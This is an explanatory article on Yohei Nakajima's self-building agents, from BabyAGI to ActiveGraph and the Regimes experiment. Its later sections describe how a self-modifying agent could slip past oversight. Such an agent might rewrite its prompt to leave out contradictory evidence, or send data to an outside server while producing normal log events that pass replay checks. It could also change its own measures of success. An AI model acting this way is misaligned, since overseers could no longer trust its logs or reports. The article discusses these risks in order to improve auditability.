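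At the end of each run, BabyFoxAGI stored a reflection on how the work had gone, and before a new run it retrieved the most relevant one to help it write the task list. E2B says the lists slowly got better as a result, but gives no measurements. The program could change its plans in this way but not its own code. Building a program that could do so became the aim of the new BabyAGI, which Nakajima put in the repository in September 2024 after moving the original to an archive.

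## Later work on agents that extend themselves

A self-building agent writes or changes its own tools, instructions or code. The animal-named versions of BabyAGI gained a new skill only when Nakajima wrote it. By September 2024 he had decided that expanding the program piece by piece was the wrong approach. In his notes to BabyAGI 2, he wrote that the best way to make a general agent was to build "the simplest thing that can build itself".

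This approach is attractive because the developer has to supply very little. If the agent needs to send an email and has no tool for doing so, it writes the tool itself. But it can also write a faulty tool, and then write other tools that depend on the faulty one.

On Every's podcast, Nakajima demonstrated Ditto, a coding agent that writes programs for its user. Unlike Ditto, a self-building agent also keeps the programs it writes so that it can use them later.

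### BabyAGI 2, 2o and 3

BabyAGI 2 keeps its abilities in a database of functions, which are small named pieces of code. In one of Nakajima's examples, the program has to get a sports score from ESPN and email it to somebody. It first checks whether it has a suitable function. If not, it divides the job into smaller functions, writes them and combines them. It can then reuse the email function for a different request. The database also lists the dependencies between functions, and the program logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every run.

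A second experimental agent in BabyAGI 2 builds functions before anybody asks for them. Given a description such as "a salesperson at a software company" and the number three, it makes up three tasks such a person might request and writes code for each. Nakajima warned that both agents were drafts that might not work as intended. In the copy of his notes on ecosyste.ms, he also wrote that the framework is for sharing ideas and not for production use.

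Nakajima released a much smaller program, *BabyAGI 2o* (Nakajima, 2024), in October 2024. It is 174 lines long and gives the model three tools. One creates or updates a tool, another installs a software package, and the last marks the task as complete. When the model submits code for a new tool, the program runs the code and adds the tool to the list. If something fails, the program sends the model the error message so that it can try again. The program stops when the model marks the task as complete or after 50 rounds, so unlike the original BabyAGI, it can't run indefinitely. Nakajima's examples, which he said "sometimes" worked, included summarising technology headlines and designing a Halloween flyer.

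BabyAGI 2o does not save its tools when it closes. It also shows why self-modification is hard to supervise. If the model updates a tool, the new version replaces the old one, and the old code remains only in that run's conversation. The program runs the model's code without a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what code can affect), so a new tool could redefine parts of the program. Nakajima told users to run it somewhere safe and said he tested it on Replit.

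BabyAGI 3 was more of a practical assistant. AgentWiki, a wiki about AI agents, describes it as a minimal agent for remembering information, doing research, sending email and scheduling.

### How ActiveGraph works

Nakajima kept returning to graphs in his experiments, which represent information as objects and the relations between them. According to AI Engineer, he used graphs to retrieve information in Instagraph and Mindgraph, and later to represent code, functions and logs. He found that memory systems built in layers repeatedly lacked a single authoritative history. ActiveGraph, which he also calls BabyAGI 4, starts from such a history. He described the design in *The Log is the Agent*, published in May 2026.

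Most agents store their instructions, tool results and memories separately, and their developers add a log to help find faults. ActiveGraph puts everything into one event log, an ordered record that the program adds to but never removes entries from. Each entry gives the type of event, what produced it, when it happened and the earlier event that caused it, if any.

The log determines a graph of the current state, much as a list of transactions determines a bank balance. If *S* is the state and *e* is an event, then

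*S*ₙ = *f*(*S*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

where *f* is a fixed rule for updating the state. Starting from an empty graph and applying the rule to every event in order always gives the same result. Nothing may edit the graph directly, because replaying the log would then fail to reproduce the edit.

Behaviours do the work. A behaviour is a piece of code, sometimes including a model call, that runs when a particular change appears in the graph. Suppose a user asks for some research and a memo about it:

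1. The request enters the log as a new goal.
2. A planning behaviour reacts by adding two tasks. The research is ready to start, but the memo is blocked until the research is finished.
3. A research behaviour does the first task, records what it found and marks the task as done.
4. The link between the tasks has a behaviour of its own, which now adds an event changing the memo from blocked to ready.
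5. A writing behaviour reacts to that change and drafts the memo.

No central program coordinates the behaviours. The research behaviour doesn't call the writing behaviour or need any information about it. Nakajima acknowledges that the idea is old. In the "blackboard" systems of the 1970s and 1980s, separate programs also worked together by reading and changing shared information, but programmers had to write narrow rules for each one. He thinks language models remove much of that difficulty.

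### Replay, forks and approval

Replay rebuilds the state of a run from its log. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so ActiveGraph saves every answer. It labels each answer with a hash, a short code calculated from the complete request. When an identical request comes up during replay, the program uses the hash to find the saved answer instead of calling the model again. A stricter form of replay also reruns the behaviours and stops at the first event that differs from the original. This would catch, for example, a behaviour whose output depended on the time of day.

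A fork copies a run up to a chosen event and then continues separately. If a run has 200 steps and the user wants to change a setting at step 150, the fork reuses the saved answers for the first 149, and the user pays only for new calls after that. The user can then compare the two final graphs. Saved answers also let a run resume after a failure. Nakajima recalled that a 500-question test lost access to its model at around question 350, and that he resumed it at about question 353.

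Approval rules control which changes take effect. A developer might let the agent add a news article freely but require a person to approve any edit to its prompts. The agent can still propose such an edit, and the proposal goes into the log whether or not the person approves it.

Nakajima's main demonstration was an investment research program. It examined three sample companies and produced 671 events and 93 objects, including 24 research questions, 25 claims and three memos. A reader can trace a claim about a company's revenue to the document it came from and the model request that extracted it. The demonstration made 103 model calls, but ActiveGraph answered them all from recorded responses, so anyone can run it offline in under 30 seconds and get the same log. The demonstration shows that the record-keeping works, but it didn't measure whether the memos were accurate or whether ActiveGraph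 did the research better than another agent would.

Some of ActiveGraph's advantages over other software are also smaller than the May paper suggested. Its comparison table listed conventional agents as unable to replay or fork a run. In *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, a follow-up dated August 2026, Nakajima noted that LangGraph, another agent framework, can do both without rerunning the steps before the fork. Temporal, a system for long-running software, also reuses recorded results. He told his conference audience that existing tools could make ordinary agents similarly easy to inspect. ActiveGraph is more distinctive in recording changes to the agent in the same log as the agent's work.

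### The argument for auditable self-modification

According to the May paper, self-modification on conventional systems is dangerous "precisely because it is invisible and irreversible". If every change to an agent's rules is recorded as an event, people can see it and return to an earlier version. They can also fork the agent, try a change on the copy and compare the results before deciding whether to keep the change.

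A record of an agent's changes to itself helps users trace failures. If BabyAGI 2o replaced a working tool with a faulty one, its user might never learn why later tasks failed. But a recorded change can still do harm. An agent could rewrite its prompt to leave contradictory evidence out of its memos, and even with the edit fully logged, somebody would have to notice it and recognise the problem. That gets harder as logs grow, and this small demonstration produced 671 events.

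The log may also be incomplete. ActiveGraph requires behaviours to use its own tools for any contact with the outside world, but it doesn't enforce this when they run. Strict replay catches violations only if they change the events. A behaviour could send a file to another server, add the same events as usual and pass the check. Ordinary mistakes leave gaps too. In two early experiments with the self-improvement program Regimes, Nakajima's code saved only the overall change in accuracy on the held-out questions, so he could not recover the individual results from the logs.

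An owner can reverse an agent's state but not its effects on the world. If an agent emails a customer and its owner then forks the run from an earlier point, the new history doesn't contain the email, but the customer still has it. Nakajima conceded this in May and examined it more closely in the follow-up, where he checked all 317,296 possible fork points in 5,540 recorded runs.

| Question about the fork | Yes | With conditions | No |
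|---|---|---|---|
| Can it rebuild the recorded state? | 317,296 | 0 | 0 |
| Can it safely continue from there? | 160,076 | 120,969 | 36,251 |
| Is the outside world as if the discarded events had never happened? | 150,230 | 24,172 | 142,894 |

The 36,251 failures in the middle row are points between a request to a model and its answer. A fork made there can't determine whether the request went through. Repeating it may only waste a model call, but repeating a payment request could charge somebody twice. In the 120,969 conditional cases, the fork must use the saved answers instead of repeating the calls. The last row is stricter because Nakajima counted every model call as an outside effect, since each one costs money that a fork can't refund.

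The runs also included 121 real forks, which copied 16,625 events without an error. None of them had copied a model request or any other recognised contact with the outside world, so they were the easy cases. Nakajima added one offline test in which a fork inherited a saved answer and didn't repeat the call. All the data came from ActiveGraph and related software. He did the analysis himself, but he looked for weaknesses in his own claims and published the ones he found.

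He also found that the order in which behaviours run can change the result. If two behaviours react to the same event, and one sets a value to 1 while the other sets it to 2, the value depends on which runs last. ActiveGraph uses a fixed order, so replay gives the same answer each time and may hide the conflict until a developer changes the order. Behaviours can also trigger themselves forever, much like BabyAGI's growing task list. To prevent this, ActiveGraph limits events, calls, time and cost, which Nakajima calls "a blunt instrument". He also notes that replay slows down as logs grow, and that the design leaves open what happens when several agents write to the same graph at once.

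### Regimes

The May paper left self-improvement as future work. Nakajima took it up in *Regimes*, published in June 2026, which tries to repair an agent that answers questions about long chat histories. The questions come from LongMemEval-S, a public set of 500. The agent usually found the right messages but gave wrong answers, for instance by missing some of the occasions it needed to count.

Regimes tests the agent on 50 questions and sorts its mistakes by cause. The cause determines which part of the agent Regimes may edit. A model then writes a repair, which must pass a code check, a sandbox trial and a retest on the same 50 questions. Finally, Regimes tries the repair on 100 held-out questions, which the model did not use when writing it, to guard against repairs that suit only the original 50. In one early run, a repair raised accuracy by 18 percentage points on the questions used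 to write it but by only 4 on held-out questions.

Nakajima repeated the process with five random splits of the question set. The table gives the results on the held-out questions.

| Split | Correct before | Correct after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 82 | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| B | 77 | 83 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| C | 71 | 76 | 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| D | 78 | 88 | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
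| E | 78 | 79 | 7 | 6 | 1.000 |

Four splits improved by 5 to 10 points and the fifth by 1. The *p* values come from a test that uses only the answers that changed. In split D, 11 of the 12 changed answers improved. If the repairs had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to be an improvement or a decline, and the chance of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, would be 2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹², or about 0.006.

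Splits A and D are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. But running five tests makes a chance finding more likely, and a standard correction for this lowers the threshold to 0.01, which only D meets. The result for D is weaker in another way, because Regimes accepted four repairs in a row there and used the same 100 questions to approve each one. The result for A is cleaner because only one repair reached the held-out questions.

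The five splits aren't independent either, because they all draw on the same 500 questions, and two random sets of 100 would share about 20. The splits total 43 improved answers and 13 worse ones, but some questions are counted more than once, so Nakajima treats the total as a description, not a significance test. The direction is encouraging, but a better estimate would need questions that weren't used to choose the repairs.

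Split E shows a flaw in the approval rule. By default, Regimes accepts any repair that doesn't lower accuracy on the held-out questions, so it accepted one that corrected five answers and spoiled five others. Regimes compared the agent with and without each new prompt repair, and the five in this split scored +1, +7, +9, 0 and +1 points. The agent still finished only 1 point above where it began. Nakajima proposed requiring a gain of about 2 points and stopping once the improvements level off, but he hadn't yet tested either change.

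Even the successful repairs were crude. They added advice to the agent's prompt, such as to trust the messages it had found and to count across all conversations. In split A, one rule was to use the most recent value for questions labelled "knowledge updates". After that repair, the agent failed a question with this label that it had previously answered correctly. The question asked how many times the user had worn a pair of shoes, so the agent needed to add up the occasions rather than use the latest value.

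Regimes sorted mistakes using the benchmark's list of where the correct evidence was, which an agent in ordinary use wouldn't have. Nakajima didn't compare this method with simply showing a model the failed questions and asking for a better prompt, which might have worked just as well. He calls this comparison the paper's main open question. He also says the experiment didn't show that an event log is necessary for this kind of improvement.

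Regimes supports the safety argument for testing changes on new examples. But its tests measured only accuracy, so a repair that made the agent less careful in some other way could pass. Regimes could edit only prompts and the way the agent ranked or arranged messages, and it couldn't rewrite its own tests. Nakajima also didn't let it change how it classified mistakes, because an agent that could change its own measurements could "move its own goalposts". That restriction is sensible, but it means Regimes is still far from a system that can build itself.

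### Further experiments and outside use

ActiveGraph Lab comes a little closer to extending itself. It reads Nakajima's blog posts and code, suggests experiments and asks his permission to run them. According to his talk, it once found an error in its own code, asked to fix it and wrote a correction that he accepted. He also used AI coding tools to improve an entry in a Pokémon card game competition, testing proposed changes in simulated games. He estimated that about 80 attempts led to 20 or 30 accepted changes. Records of the failed attempts helped the coding agent avoid repeating them.

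There is little outside evidence on whether any of this works better than the alternatives. *Decision4Rec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, uses ActiveGraph in its design, and its released code runs an earlier version of its agent on ActiveGraph. The reported experiments ran separately, without the event log. A newsletter post praised the paper *The Log is the Agent* but included no test of the software. AI Engineer was more critical in its write-up of Nakajima's talk, pointing out that the Regimes gains he had called statistically significant were significant on only two splits.

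No independent replication of Regimes seems to have appeared. Nakajima published the code and the results for each question, so others can check his statistics. He didn't publish the saved model responses but offered to share them on request. Without them, an outsider would have to call the models again and might get different answers.

### Views on AI's future

Nakajima told GeekWire in 2025 that "we'll see AI doing more work than humans", meaning that AI would contribute more to output, but he gave no date. The prediction doesn't necessarily imply that most people will lose their jobs, because total output could grow while people continue to work. In the same interview he named agent authorisation and the governance of AI in large companies among the trends that interested him. Authorisation means deciding what an agent may do on somebody's behalf, which ActiveGraph's approval rules address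 on a small scale.

He told Every that AI systems would become more personal, with models that learn from each user's habits. In his 2026 talk, he suggested that agents would need a record of their own experience however well they reasoned, because they couldn't work out what they did last month by reasoning alone. He compared this to human memory and sleep, but said he was not an expert in training models. His ActiveGraph papers treat self-modification as a matter of reliability and accountability rather than a possible catastrophe.
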